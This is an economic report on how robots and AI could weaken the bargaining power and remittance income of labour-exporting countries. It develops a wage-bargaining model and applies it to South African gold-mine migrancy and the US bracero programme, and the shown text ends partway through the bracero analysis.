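# How automation could erode the bargaining power of labour-exporting and remittance-dependent countries

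## Where a labour-exporting country's bargaining power comes from

Labour-exporting countries have large numbers of citizens working abroad, such as Nepalis in the Gulf, Tajiks in Russia and Filipinos almost everywhere. The money these workers send to their families, called remittances, is some countries' largest source of foreign income. A few governments have also used their workers as a bargaining asset, pressing the countries that employ them for better wages and legal protections, and sometimes for favours unrelated to labour. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce both the income and the bargaining power, because they may let employers in richer countries get the work done without migrant workers. How much of either would be lost is uncertain and varies considerably between pairs of countries.

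A sending country is one whose citizens go abroad to work, a destination country is one that employs them, and a migration corridor is the flow of workers and money between one sending country and one destination. Corridors matter because a government's bargaining position can differ sharply between them. It may bargain hard over its nurses in one country and have no say over its farm workers in another.

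### The size of the money

According to Our World in Data's *Remittances*, remittance statistics include both transfers from migrants to households at home and the pay of people who work in a country where they do not live, such as seasonal and border workers. Statisticians fill gaps in the records with values from neighbouring years or estimates from past trends. Cash that workers carry home often goes uncounted.

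In 2025, low- and middle-income countries other than China received $687.1 billion in remittances and $333.5 billion in foreign direct investment, the money that foreign companies put into businesses they own or control. Both figures are from the World Bank's latest count, in its *International Debt Report 2026*, as reported by the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran in *ਦੇਸ਼ ਦੀ ਅਰਥਵਿਵਸਥਾ ਦੀ ਰੀੜ੍ਹ ਬਣੇ ਪ੍ਰਵਾਸੀ ਭਾਰਤੀ* (2026). In 2011 the two flows were about equal, with $313.3 billion in remittances and $316.6 billion in foreign direct investment. Remittances have since more than doubled, while foreign direct investment has grown by about 5 per cent.

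Other estimates of this total differ, but the rest of this report doesn't depend on which is right. For 2024, the World Bank first estimated $685 billion, and its later blog post *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gave $653 billion. For 2025, Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026) gives an estimate of $728.6 billion from the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency. The $687.1 billion figure is lower presumably in part because it leaves out China, which received about $48 billion in 2024.

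IFAD put remittances at more than four times official development assistance, the aid that governments give. Its lead author, Pedro de Vasconcelos, said in allAfrica's *Outpacing Foreign Aid, Migrant Remittances Are a Lifeline* (2026) that migrants send more than aid and foreign direct investment combined. Remittances are also steadier than investment. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, remittances to low- and middle-income countries rose by 1 per cent while foreign direct investment fell by 1.3 per cent, according to the United Nations economist Huang (2025) in *Developments in global remittance flows and implications for sustainable development*.

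Migrants typically send home $300 to $400 at a time, nine or ten times a year, and around three quarters of the money goes on immediate needs such as food, shelter and utilities. The money belongs to families, so governments can't spend it, but they value it because it brings in the dollars their countries need to pay for imports and service foreign debts. Low- and middle-income countries paid $1.4 trillion in principal and interest on their external debt in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026).

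The countries that receive the most remittances are mostly not the ones that depend on them most. India received $150.7 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as second-placed Mexico, but that was only a few per cent of India's GDP. Dependence is usually measured by remittances as a share of the receiving country's GDP. Averaged over 2021–2023, the ten most dependent developing economies on this measure were, in no particular order, Nepal, Tonga, Tajikistan, Lebanon, Samoa, Honduras, Kyrgyzstan, El Salvador, the Gambia and Comoros. In 2025 remittances came to 30 per cent of GDP in Honduras, 28 per cent in El Salvador and 27 per cent in Nicaragua. IFAD counted 23 countries above 10 per cent, and nine where remittances exceed all earnings from exports of goods and services, as reported in 金融界's *2025年流向中低收入国家移民汇款达7286亿美元，国际农业发展基金报告披露* (2026).

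The ratio of remittances to GDP can change quickly, and a fall is not always a bad sign. It can fall because remittances shrink or because the rest of the economy grows faster than they do. In Kyrgyzstan, remittances were worth about 32 per cent of GDP in 2021 but only 17.7 per cent three years later, even though several Central Asian countries were heading for record inflows.

Much of the world's remittance money comes from a few places. Workers in the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council sent $161 billion abroad in 2025, up 13.6 per cent in a year and more than workers in any other bloc (Pereira, *GCC remittances hit record $161 billion in 2025, highest globally*). The United States is the main source for Latin America, and Russia for the former Soviet republics. A labour-exporting country therefore often depends on one destination far more than on the others, which affects what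 it can ask for.

### Dependence in both directions

Migration diplomacy is a government's use of migration policy to gain something from another government or put pressure on it. In *Migration Diplomacy in World Politics* (2019), the political scientists Fiona Adamson and Gerasimos Tsourapas argue that a state's options depend on whether people mainly leave it, arrive in it or pass through it. They also argue that the bargaining can benefit both governments or benefit one while harming the other.

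A sending country can threaten to withhold workers, formally through a deployment ban, which stops citizens from taking jobs in a given country or occupation. The Philippines is the best-known user of such bans. A destination country has more options. It can refuse new visas, expel the workers it already has, or tax their remittances. In 1990, after Yemen declined to back the military response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges under which Yemenis lived and worked in the kingdom. Several hundred thousand went home within months, to an economy that had depended partly on their wages.

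Taxes are a milder tool. The United States has taxed remittances at 1 per cent since January 2026. According to one estimate cited by Huang, this will reduce remittances from the country by about 1.6 per cent. India and Mexico stand to lose most in dollars. Relative to national income, the biggest losers are El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras and Jamaica, none of which can respond with a similar measure.

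*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains why a trading relationship can give one side more power than the other. Its main case is Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner from its ability to interrupt the trade. How much influence depends on what the partner gains from the trade and how hard the partner would find it to replace. If a small country does half its trade with a large one, and this makes up 2 per cent of the large country's trade, both would lose from a break but only the small country would be in serious trouble.

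Labour works similarly, except that the workers are inside the destination's borders, so the destination can also use them as leverage. *Labor Migrants as Political Leverage* (Tsourapas, 2018) examines how Libya and Jordan used Egyptian workers to press Egypt, a much stronger state than either. Tsourapas argues that such pressure succeeds when the sending state can neither absorb the returning workers at home nor find another country to take them. By the same logic, a sender's ban works when employers can't find other workers or machines to do the job, so automation could weaken it.

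### A simple bargain

Suppose an employer abroad wants a worker for a month. The worker could earn *h* at home. The employer's cheapest alternative to this worker would cost *m* for the same work, and the alternative might be a machine, a local worker or a migrant from some other country. These two numbers are the fallbacks, meaning what each side gets if no deal is made. Any wage between them leaves both better off than no deal, and where the wage lands in that range depends on the sender's bargaining strength, *b*, a number from 0 to 1:

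w = h + b(m − h)

Here *w* is pay plus conditions, such as housing, insurance and days off, converted into money. If b is 0, the worker gets no more than he would earn at home, and if b is 1, the employer saves nothing by hiring him.

If a worker can earn h = $300 a month at home, the employer's fallback costs m = $700, and the worker gets a share b = 0.5 of the $400 gap on top of home earnings, the wage is $500. If a machine can then do the same work for $500 a month, including its purchase, its repairs and the people who mind it, the employer's fallback drops to $500, the gap shrinks to $200, and the wage falls to $400. This happens even if the employer never buys the machine, as long as buying it is a credible option.

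Suppose instead that workers from a rival country were already available at $450. Then m was $450 and the wage was $375, so a $500 machine would not change the wage. A sender that already competes with cheaper senders has lost most of the bargaining power that automation could erode.

Home earnings matter as well, and technology can hit them too. Leave the machine at $500 and let h fall to $200, perhaps because software has taken over the office jobs that returning workers used to find. The wage drops again, from $400 to $350, though nothing has changed in the destination. (An offer from a second destination would work the other way, like a rise in h.)

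| Situation, with b = 0.5 | h | m | Wage w | Worker's loss if the deal breaks (w − h) | Employer's loss if the deal breaks (m − w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cheap alternative | $300 | $700 | $500 | $200 | $200 |
| Machine at $500 | $300 | $500 | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| Rival workers at $450, with or without the machine | $300 | $450 | $375 | $75 | $75 |
| Machine at $500 and lower home earnings | $200 | $500 | $350 | $150 | $150 |

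The last column is a crude measure of the sender's leverage. If a government holds back 100,000 workers, their employers lose $20 million a month in the first row and $10 million in the second, so the machine halves the force of a ban before any worker has lost a job. But leverage also depends on what the ban does to the sender. The workers' loss, in the column beside it, shrinks by the same amount, but $10 million a month is negligible in a large rich economy and may be serious in a small poor one. Foreign-exchange earnings fall by even more, because the country loses all the money those workers were sending, not just the part above what they could earn at home.

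Pay is lower in the bottom row than in the second, yet both sides lose more if the deal breaks, because cheaper workers are a better bargain for the employer. In theory a ban would therefore do more damage, but a government whose citizens have little to come home to will find a ban harder to sustain, which amounts to a lower b.

The formula also implies that the senders that have bargained best have the most to lose from a machine. When the machine cuts m from $700 to $500, the wage falls from $660 to $480 for a sender with b = 0.9, but only from $340 to $320 for a sender with b = 0.1, whose workers already earn little more than they would at home. Even these workers lose their jobs if the machine costs less than h ($300 in the first example), because no wage then suits both sides and the employer stops hiring.

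A machine that does most of a job cannot replace the worker on its own, so it may not lower m, the cost of the employer's best alternative to the migrant. If the machine covers four-fifths of the tasks for $250 a month, and a local employee would want $450 to come in and do the rest, the alternative still costs $700 and the migrant's wage doesn't change. For the same reason, AI exposure, the share of an occupation's work that current AI could speed up or do, is weak evidence by itself about wages or jobs. m can also rise if local workers age or turn away from a trade, and a machine may then do no more than keep m at its earlier level.

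The weakest part of the formula is b, because nobody can observe it directly. An analyst can attribute any high wage to a high b, which explains nothing. It helps to identify concrete things that should raise b, such as a government that can enforce a ban without its citizens leaving through a neighbouring country, an employer who can't wait because a crop is ripe, or families with enough savings to go some months without a transfer.

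One instrument for raising b is the bilateral labour agreement, a treaty or memorandum between two governments on recruiting, paying and protecting migrant workers. A typical agreement fixes a model contract, limits what recruiters may charge, and names an office to hear complaints. Some set a minimum wage. These common terms keep workers from the same country from underbidding one another. However, many agreements are memoranda that no court will enforce, and a destination country can sign one with each of a dozen labour-exporting countries and play them off against each other. A wage floor also means that automation harms workers through lost jobs rather than lower wages. If the floor is $500 and a machine costs $480, the wage can't fall to compete, so the employer buys the machine.

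### From wages to money sent home

What reaches the sending country follows from simple multiplication:

remittances = workers × wage × share sent home

A country's remittances equal, by definition, the number of its workers abroad times their average pay times the share of that pay they send home. If 20 per cent of the jobs disappear, the remaining workers earn 10 per cent less and the share stays the same, remittances fall by 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). For example, 100,000 workers who earn $500 a month and send home 60 per cent of it remit $30 million a month. If 80,000 workers earn $450, they remit $21.6 million. To keep the total at $30 million, they would have to send home 83 per cent of their pay, which few people with rent to pay could manage.

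IFAD found that remittances to low- and middle-income countries grew by 94 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while the number of migrants from those countries grew by 28 per cent. The average migrant therefore sent about 52 per cent more. Some of that increase is dollar inflation, and some may be money that people used to carry by hand and now send through apps. But most of the decade's growth in remittances came from the second and third terms of the identity, pay and the share sent home, rather than from the number of workers.

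Migrants send home a larger share of their earnings when they fear deportation. In 2025, as the United States stepped up deportations, Central American migrants sent more to build up savings at home while they could. The Inter-American Development Bank (2026) estimated that remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean reached a record $173.7 billion that year, and expected growth to slow in 2026 as the unusual conditions eased. When asked in September 2026 about tougher migration policies, IFAD's de Vasconcelos said the figures did not yet show a reduction.

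Remittances might not fall for a while even if automation had already begun to reduce demand for new recruits. Huang found that remittances usually change one to two years after migration does, because new arrivals need time to find work and save. If employers stopped recruiting, the workers already abroad would keep sending money home. Record remittances today are therefore weak evidence that automation isn't reducing demand for new recruits.

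### Machines that add jobs

Automation can reduce demand for workers by doing their tasks, which economists call the substitution effect. It can also increase demand for workers by making a product cheaper or the whole economy richer, which they call the scale effect.

If a firm needs 100 workers to build ten houses a year, and new equipment cuts the labour in each house by 40 per cent, it can build the same ten houses with 60 workers. This is the substitution effect. But the houses are also cheaper, so the firm sells more of them. If sales rise to 13 houses, it needs 78 workers, still fewer than before, and if they rise to 18, it needs 108. Sales must rise by two-thirds for the firm to need as many workers as it did originally, and whether that happens in a real market depends mostly on how much more people buy when the price falls. Demand for flats in a fast-growing city might rise that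 much, but demand for potatoes would not.

The scale effect can also raise demand for workers in other trades. A country that gets richer from software may hire more nannies, cooks and builders, including some from abroad, even if the software doesn't change their work. The World Economic Forum expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million between 2025 and 2030. It expected clerical jobs to be among those lost, and demand to grow in trades including farm work, construction and care. From these forecasts, Huang expected weaker prospects for countries that send routine industrial or clerical workers and better ones for those that can supply carers and technologists, but considered the overall effect uncertain.

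The Forum's forecast of a global gain of two million jobs deserves some caution because it can hide large losses in particular migration corridors. For example, a Japanese nursing home is unlikely to hire a Filipino clerk who loses a job in Dubai. The forecast also dates from early 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since.

The two effects can also raise a sending country's employment abroad while reducing its remittances and bargaining power. Suppose the equipment has made it easier for the firm with 18 houses and 108 workers to do without its workers, so that the wage falls from $500 to $400. Employment is still up 8 per cent, but if workers send home the same share of their pay, remittances are down by almost 14 per cent, and a threat to withhold the workers has lost much of its force. A labour ministry that counted only departures would miss both losses. Conversely, if machines take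 over the routine part of a job and leave a part that nobody else can do, a smaller number of migrants may end up better paid and harder to replace.

For any migration corridor, the number of workers the destination still wants, the amount of money sent home, and how much the sending government can demand are best considered separately. How much the government can demand depends on the employer's cheapest current alternative, and whether that is a machine or a migrant from a poorer country. It also depends on what the workers would do if they had to go home and which government could hold out longer if the deal broke down. Where jobs or wages have already fallen, it matters whether machines caused the fall or something else that happened at the same time did.

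## Foreign miners in South Africa's gold mines

For most of the twentieth century, South Africa's gold mines relied on men from neighbouring countries, chiefly Lesotho, Malawi and Mozambique. One sending country withdrew nearly all its workers, and the sending countries later tried to bargain as a group. Foreign miners eventually lost most of the jobs, some because of mechanisation but probably more because of the gold price and pressure to hire South Africans.

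### How the mines recruited

The mining companies recruited black workers jointly instead of competing for them. Their industry association, the Chamber of Mines, ran recruiting agencies across the region, first the Witwatersrand Native Labour Association, which Malawians called Wenela, and later The Employment Bureau of Africa (TEBA). Formal recruiting in colonial Malawi began in 1903, according to Harvey Banda's *The decline in mine migrancy and increase in informal labour migration* (2017). The colonial government had imposed hut taxes, so men needed cash. In the early twentieth century, a month's work paid 3 shillings on a Malawian plantation and 30 to 45 shillings in the Transvaal mines.

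South Africa surrounds Lesotho, whose people, the Basotho, could cross the border and work freely until 1963. After that, South African law required permits and exempted only the mining companies. Men signed mining contracts of up to a year, lived in single-sex barracks and went home when the contract ended. *Migration, Remittances and 'Development' in Lesotho* (Crush, Dodson and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Southern African Migration Programme, found that almost half of Lesotho's households had a member in the mines in the late 1970s.

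Mozambique's government had the most lucrative arrangement. From 1928, after the first six months of a contract, its miners had to take 60 per cent of their pay in local currency at home. South Africa transferred this money in gold at the official price (Fion de Vletter, *The Implications of Changing Migration Patterns in Southern Africa*, 1994). Once the market price rose far above the official one in the 1970s, the government could pay its miners at the old rate and keep the difference until 1978.

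Real wages for black gold miners did not rise between 1911 and 1971, according to Robert Lucas's *Mines and Migrants in South Africa* (1985). The official gold price, about $36 an ounce, limited what the mines could pay, and white farmers opposed any competition from the mines for South African workers. The mines could also cheaply replace one country's miners with another's. When Tanzania and Zambia stopped sending men in the 1960s, the mines carried on much as before. By 1973 foreigners made up about 78 per cent of black mineworkers.

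### Malawi pulls out

In April 1974 a plane taking Malawian miners home crashed at Francistown in Botswana and killed 74 of them. Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, banned recruiting and called the rest of the miners home. The Chamber of Mines and the South African government tried and failed to change his mind.

The crash explains the timing of the ban better than the reason for it. The historian Banda argues that the president wanted workers for the tobacco and tea estates that his government was promoting with free land and cheap loans. The president had urged Malawians in 1973 to stop going abroad, and in March 1974, a month before the crash, his government stopped recruitment for Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). The ban is therefore a poor example of migration diplomacy, because the president wanted the workers themselves rather than a better contract for them. But it does show how the mines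 responded when a large supplier of labour withdrew.

Lutando Myataza (1995), in *Foreign Labour Migration to South Africa After Apartheid*, a thesis that draws on the main histories of the industry, gives the number of miners from each country at the end of each year, in thousands:

| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malawi | 128.0 | 73.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
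| Mozambique | 99.4 | 101.8 | 118.0 | 48.6 | 37.7 |
| Lesotho | 87.2 | 78.3 | 85.5 | 96.4 | 109.2 |
| All foreign miners | 335.9 | 273.4 | 242.9 | 202.8 | 204.3 |

A second shock began with a coup in Portugal, also in April 1974, which led to Mozambique's independence under the socialist movement Frelimo. The new government sent a record number of men to the mines in 1975, but in 1976 its new administrative procedures cut that number by more than half, apparently by accident.

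The mines filled the gap partly with other foreigners, hiring more Basotho and, in 1976, employing nearly 27,000 men from Rhodesia under an agreement that soon lapsed. Mostly, though, they raised pay until South Africans would take the work. Lucas found that real wages for black and other nonwhite mineworkers tripled between 1971 and 1978, while the foreign share of the workforce fell from 62 to 38 per cent. His figures cover all mining, which relied less on foreigners than gold mining did. Mine managers settled on a target of 60 per cent South Africans and 40 per cent foreigners so that they would never again depend on one outside source.

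Malawi's ban does not fully explain the higher wages, which had begun to rise before April 1974. The gold price had started to climb in 1971, strikes in Durban had pushed up pay in other industries, and a book by the economist Francis Wilson had drawn attention to miners' conditions. According to Myataza, the higher gold price made a better-paid, local workforce affordable, but the mines resisted the change until the withdrawals forced them to make it.

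Under the earlier bargaining formula, Malawi's departure removed a source of cheaper labour and so raised what the mines had to pay everyone else, which benefited Basotho and South African miners. Malawi's government could not find work at home for all the men it had recalled. Many refused the low wages on the estates, and others went back to South Africa informally. By 1978 the government was asking the mines to take 20,000 men a year. The mines took fewer, and formal recruiting ended in the late 1980s after the two governments disagreed over HIV testing.

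### The Southern African Labour Commission

In 1980 the countries that supplied miners, and some that had done so in the past, formed the Southern African Labour Commission. They planned to negotiate jointly for better conditions, so that South Africa could not play them off against each other, and eventually to end the migrant labour system. In theory their position was strong, since foreigners still made up about 40 per cent of the mining workforce.

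De Vletter concludes that the Commission never worked out how to use that leverage. Its members publicly called for withdrawal while their government delegations travelled to Johannesburg to ask privately for larger quotas for their own workers, at the expense of the other members. In 1984 Mozambique hosted a meeting of the Commission among banners calling for migrant workers to come home. It signed the Nkomati Accord, a security pact with South Africa, the same year, and a larger quota of miners was a key issue in the joint economic talks that followed. De Vletter was writing as a consultant for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and was openly scornful of the Commission, but Myataza's thesis supports the main point. In the early 1980s Mozambique's labour ministry asked the Chamber every year to take more men.

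The Commission's muddle only partly explains the sending countries' weak position. Before the Commission existed, the International Labour Organization (ILO) had proposed an association of sending countries that would withdraw their workers over 15 years, with international help to create jobs at home. The Chamber urged the main suppliers not to join, and in 1979 it drew up its own plan to replace every foreign miner within five years, so the threat of a 15-year withdrawal gave the sending countries little leverage. By then South Africa had a large pool of unemployed men, many of whom had wanted mining jobs since the wage rises of the 1970s. The sending countries had no comparable alternative to the mines. On de Vletter's figures, Lesotho's remittances came to more than half of its gross national product, and its government also earned tax and interest on miners' pay.

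South Africa also threatened to send foreign workers home, and it carried out the threat at least in part. In 1986 it accused Mozambique of sheltering African National Congress fighters and ordered all legal Mozambican workers to leave when their contracts ended. The mines and farms that employed them objected, and the government softened the order and withdrew it two years later. The Mozambican miners were reprieved mostly because their employers did not want to lose trained men.

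By the early 1990s the Commission had turned to planning for possible expulsions and then to the emigration of doctors and lecturers. It also adopted a social charter of workers' rights in Lusaka, and a conference statement published by SARDC, a regional documentation centre, recommended the charter to governments. In de Vletter's view, the National Union of Mineworkers, which South African and foreign miners built together from 1982, did far more for migrants than their governments had. Basotho miners joined the union partly over a policy of their own government. A 1974 law made them defer most of their basic wage, 60 per cent for much of the period, into a bank account they could draw on only in Lesotho. The policy secured foreign exchange for the country at no cost to the mines.

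### Fewer Basotho miners, more money

Lesotho benefited most from the changes of the 1970s. The mines employed an average of 99,707 Basotho in 1990 and 46,082 in 2006, according to TEBA records reproduced by Crush and colleagues. Counts that include everyone who held a job at some point in the year are higher, at about 127,000 for 1990. The Migration Policy Institute's *Lesotho* put the number below 43,000 in late 2010. The share of Lesotho's households with a miner fell from about half in the early 1980s to 12 per cent in 2002.

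Young men lost the most. According to the mineworkers' union, the mines have taken no new recruits from Lesotho since 2002. When Crush and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 migrant households in 2005, fewer than 3 per cent of the miners were under 25 and more than half were over 40. A generation earlier, most miners had been in their twenties and thirties and had expected a son to take over their job.

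Even so, Crush and colleagues concluded that total remittances from the mines went up. They took the evidence from Lesotho government figures, in maloti (M), a currency worth the same as the South African rand:

| | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basotho miners (average) | 93,519 | 81,357 | 58,224 | 48,962 |
| Average annual wage | M12,321 | M19,186 | M30,131 | M42,116 |
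| Total wages | M1,474m | M1,952m | M1,956m | M2,442m |
| Estimated remittances | M1,104m | M1,392m | M1,394m | M1,795m |

Jobs fell by 48 per cent, but remittances rose by 63 per cent because the average wage more than tripled. Total wages are somewhat higher than the first two rows multiplied together, evidently because the government used a higher count of miners.

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, though, and consumer prices in South Africa rather more than doubled over the same years. After inflation, the average wage rose by roughly half and total remittances fell by roughly a quarter. Higher pay per worker made up for about half of the fall in remittances caused by job losses.

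The remittance estimates are also less reliable than they appear in the table. In six of the thirteen years from 1992 to 2004, the estimate is exactly 71.3 per cent of total wages. The Central Bank of Lesotho's *Emerging trends in the migration of Basotho Miners* cites a 1992–93 survey in which miners sent or carried home that same share. So at least in those years, the government was multiplying the wage bill by a fixed ratio, and the figures cannot show whether miners changed how much of their pay they sent home.

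The household survey implies a much smaller total. Families with a miner said they received M10,677 a year on average. Even with the higher count of miners, that would come to about M620 million, a third of the official estimate for 2004. The true figure is probably between the two, because relatives at home answered the survey, and they may not know about money that a miner draws from his deferred pay and spends himself. One miner's wife told interviewers that she had no idea what her husband earned.

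There is less doubt that a rising sum went to a shrinking number of families, whom Crush and colleagues describe as something of a "rural aristocracy". Some other households turned to women's migration, mostly for domestic work in South Africa, but domestic workers sent home an average of M3,632 a year, about a third of what miners sent.

The share of pay that miners sent home could also have fallen. In October 1995 South Africa offered permanent residence to long-serving foreign miners, and the Central Bank of Lesotho asked Basotho miners what they would do. About a third planned to move their families to South Africa, and this group expected to send home 30 per cent of their pay. In the scenario the bank considered most likely, remittances would fall by 25 per cent with no change in the number of miners or their wages.

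### How much Lesotho depended on the mines

Estimates of Lesotho's dependence on remittances at its height differ widely. *Why Lesotho's remittance 'safety net' was never really its own* (African Arguments, 2026) uses World Bank data to put remittances at 236 per cent of GDP in 1987. The Central Bank of Lesotho gives a range of 40 to 45 per cent of gross national product over the years.

Most of the gap comes from what each ratio measures. GDP counts only what people produce inside Lesotho, while GNP adds what its residents earn abroad, so the miners' wages count in both the numerator and the denominator of the GNP ratio. The numerators probably differ too, since international remittance statistics count contract miners' whole pay, while the Central Bank counted only what they sent or took home.

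If GDP was 100 and miners' total pay was 236, GNP would be 336. If miners sent home 71.3 per cent of their pay, they would have sent 168, or 50 per cent of GNP. This is close to the Central Bank's range, so the two figures can describe the same economy. The first is a better guide to how small Lesotho's own production was compared with its miners' wages, and the second to how much of the national income the families were living on.

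Remittances to Lesotho are now about a fifth of GDP. Their share of GDP has collapsed since 1987, as African Arguments says, but the amount of money fell much less. African Arguments dates the start of the decline to 1988, when wages were rising and two years before the number of Basotho miners peaked. The early fall in the share was therefore probably due to growth in the rest of the economy, but the later fall came with mass job losses.

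### Why the jobs went

The decline had two phases with different causes. Between 1990 and 2001, total employment in the mines that TEBA counted fell by 45 per cent, from 376,473 to 207,547. If Basotho had kept their 1990 share of jobs, about 55,000 would still have been working in the mines in 2001, compared with the actual 49,483. The shrinking of the whole industry therefore explains about nine-tenths of the 50,000 jobs that Basotho lost in those years.

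After 2001 the gold price rose and the mines hired again. They added 60,000 workers by 2006, but the number of Basotho kept falling. If Basotho had kept their share of the jobs, there would have been nearly 64,000 Basotho miners in 2006 rather than 46,000. Crush and colleagues attribute the difference to pressure from the South African government to employ locals. The treaty between the two countries gave Lesotho no protection. According to *Labour Migration*, a chapter from the report of a South African government commission on the labour market, the treaty allowed recruitment only where South African labour was not available.

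Preference for locals can't explain the first phase. The same commission found that between 1986 and 1994 the number of South Africans in the mines fell by 42 per cent and the number of foreigners by only 29 per cent. Foreign miners had more experience. At the mining company Anglo American they held 70 per cent of the most skilled jobs in 1985, and their share of its workforce rose from about 40 per cent that year to 47 per cent in 1993. De Vletter concluded that the industry was unlikely to phase them out. That was reasonable in 1994, but the mines stopped training Basotho to replace the experienced men, and the advantage was lost as those men left.

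It is harder to determine how much of the first phase was due to automation. Crush and colleagues blame a stagnant gold price, which forced low-grade mines to close. African Arguments adds that the remaining ore was thinner and deeper, and so cost more to mine. De Vletter names both labour-saving technology and the gold price as causes of the 26 per cent fall in gold-mining jobs between 1986 and 1991, and the Migration Policy Institute lists mechanisation first among the causes. None of these sources estimates how many jobs were lost to each cause.

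Gold output held up better than jobs, which is some evidence that machines replaced miners. African Arguments reports that official production data show no clear break in trend until 2004, long after employment had begun to fall, so output per worker presumably rose. But closing the least productive mines would have raised average output per worker too. The recovery after 2001 also counts against a large role for machines, because mines took on tens of thousands of workers when the gold price improved. Mines that had replaced men with equipment could have used the equipment instead.

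Mechanisation may also have hurt foreign miners less directly. De Vletter notes that more mechanised mines wanted better-educated recruits, and foreign miners had less schooling on average than South Africans. Experts in the 1980s expected this to favour a permanent, local workforce. The demand for schooling may have contributed to the end of recruitment in Lesotho, though political pressure alone would explain that.

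On this evidence, automation was a secondary cause of Lesotho's losses. It contributed even less to the sending countries' loss of bargaining power, most of which occurred in the 1970s, when the mines found that they could afford to hire South Africans.

### What replaced the mines

Clothing became Lesotho's next big source of foreign income. Investors, mostly from Taiwan, had set up garment factories there during apartheid to get around sanctions on South African exports. The industry grew quickly under the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), a United States law that gives clothing and other goods from many African countries preferential access to the American market. By the time Crush and colleagues wrote, more than 40,000 women worked in the factories.

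The factories replaced some of the export income but did little for the men who had lost it. They hired almost only women and paid far less than the mines. Many men who might once have worked in the mines instead looked for casual construction or farm work in South Africa, often without permits. Workers without permits have little protection, and officials in Lesotho described employers who called the police just before payday to avoid paying them.

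Like the mines, the garment trade proved vulnerable to decisions made in one foreign country. In April 2025 the United States imposed steep tariffs on Lesotho's exports. American buyers cut their orders, factories shortened shifts or closed, and the government declared a two-year state of disaster as unemployment passed 30 per cent. In 2026 the United States renewed AGOA for less than a year, and buyers have been slow to order.

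## Mexican farm workers in the United States

When Malawi recalled its miners, South Africa's mines raised pay and hired other people. Farms in the United States faced a similar shock at the end of 1964, when the US government stopped admitting seasonal workers from Mexico, but they hired few replacements. Instead, they bought machines for the crops that machines could pick, mostly after the workers had left, and grew less of some other crops.

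### What Mexico could demand

Mexico and the United States signed their first agreement on the workers, known as braceros, on 4 August 1942. The war was drawing Americans off the farms, and Mexico got good terms. The agreement, reproduced on the website Immigration History as revised in 1943, banned discrimination, guaranteed the workers' travel both ways, set a minimum wage of 30 cents an hour and forbade farmers to use braceros to displace Americans or cut wages. The US government employed the workers until 1948, so Mexico could complain to Washington when a farmer broke the terms.

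Mexico used this position most forcefully against Texas. In 1943 it refused to send braceros there because of widespread discrimination against Mexicans. According to *State Governments and Foreign Policy* (2007), the embargo hurt several of the state's interest groups as well as its pride, and Texas responded by setting up a Good Neighbor Commission to improve relations. Mexico still barred braceros from Texas in the agreement of February 1948.

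The embargo was weak because Mexicans could cross the border without a contract. Doing so also let them avoid the bribes that officials at Mexican recruitment centres often demanded, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*. Between 1947 and 1949 the United States admitted 74,600 braceros from Mexico and gave contracts to 142,000 Mexicans who were already in the country illegally. Mexico could not raise *m*, the cost of the employer's best alternative in the earlier bargaining formula, because employers could hire Mexicans who had crossed without a contract.

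American officials twice bypassed the Mexican government to bring in Mexican workers. In late 1948 they let workers in despite the February agreement. Mexico cancelled the agreement and the State Department apologised, but by then the braceros were at work, Time's *Mexico North of the Border* reported. In January 1954, with talks over a new agreement stalled, the United States began hiring at the border without Mexico's consent. *Mientras México negociaba* ("While Mexico was negotiating"; García y Griego, 1999) examines this episode. Mexico sent soldiers and police to hold back the crowds of men at Mexicali, but they failed, and Mexico signed a new agreement in March.

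The programme then grew to its peak of about 460,000 braceros in 1956. Mexico had less say over it than in 1942, and the largest wage increase of the later years came from the Kennedy administration, which in March 1962 required farmers to pay braceros at least the statewide average wage, partly to make them less attractive to hire. Mexico wanted the programme to continue and argued in 1963 that without it the men would cross illegally, but Congress let it lapse.

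### What happened when the braceros left

Supporters of ending the bracero programme expected farm wages and jobs for Americans to increase. In 1966 the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, reported that both had, citing a rise in farm wages in 1965. But wages also rose in states that had never employed braceros.

In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) made the comparison that Wirtz had not. Nobody had compiled bracero numbers for most states, so they collected them from government archives, along with wage data from farm surveys. They divided the states by the share of seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas) the share was above 20 per cent, and it averaged about a third in the late 1950s. A second group of states had a few braceros, and a third group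 had none. If losing braceros raised wages, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the six states than elsewhere.

Standard economics predicts how much faster. In the 2017 version of the paper, the economists assume that labour accounts for 39 per cent of farm income (s_L), equipment for 54 per cent (s_K), and land and materials for 7 per cent (s_T). They also assume that farms can swap one input for another with an elasticity of 1.6, where a higher number means easier swapping. If nothing else about farming can change, the predicted wage rise is approximately:

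share of workers lost × (s_T + s_K × s_L) ÷ (s_L + s_T) ÷ 1.6

This comes to about 0.4 times the share of workers lost. If farms can buy more equipment of the kind they already use, the term with s_K disappears and the multiplier drops to about 0.1. The prediction changes again if farms can switch to a different method or a different crop:

| What farms can change | Multiplier | Predicted wage rise where braceros were 30% of workers |
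| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 12% |
| Amount of existing equipment | 0.1 | 3% |
| Equipment, methods and crops | 0 | 0% |

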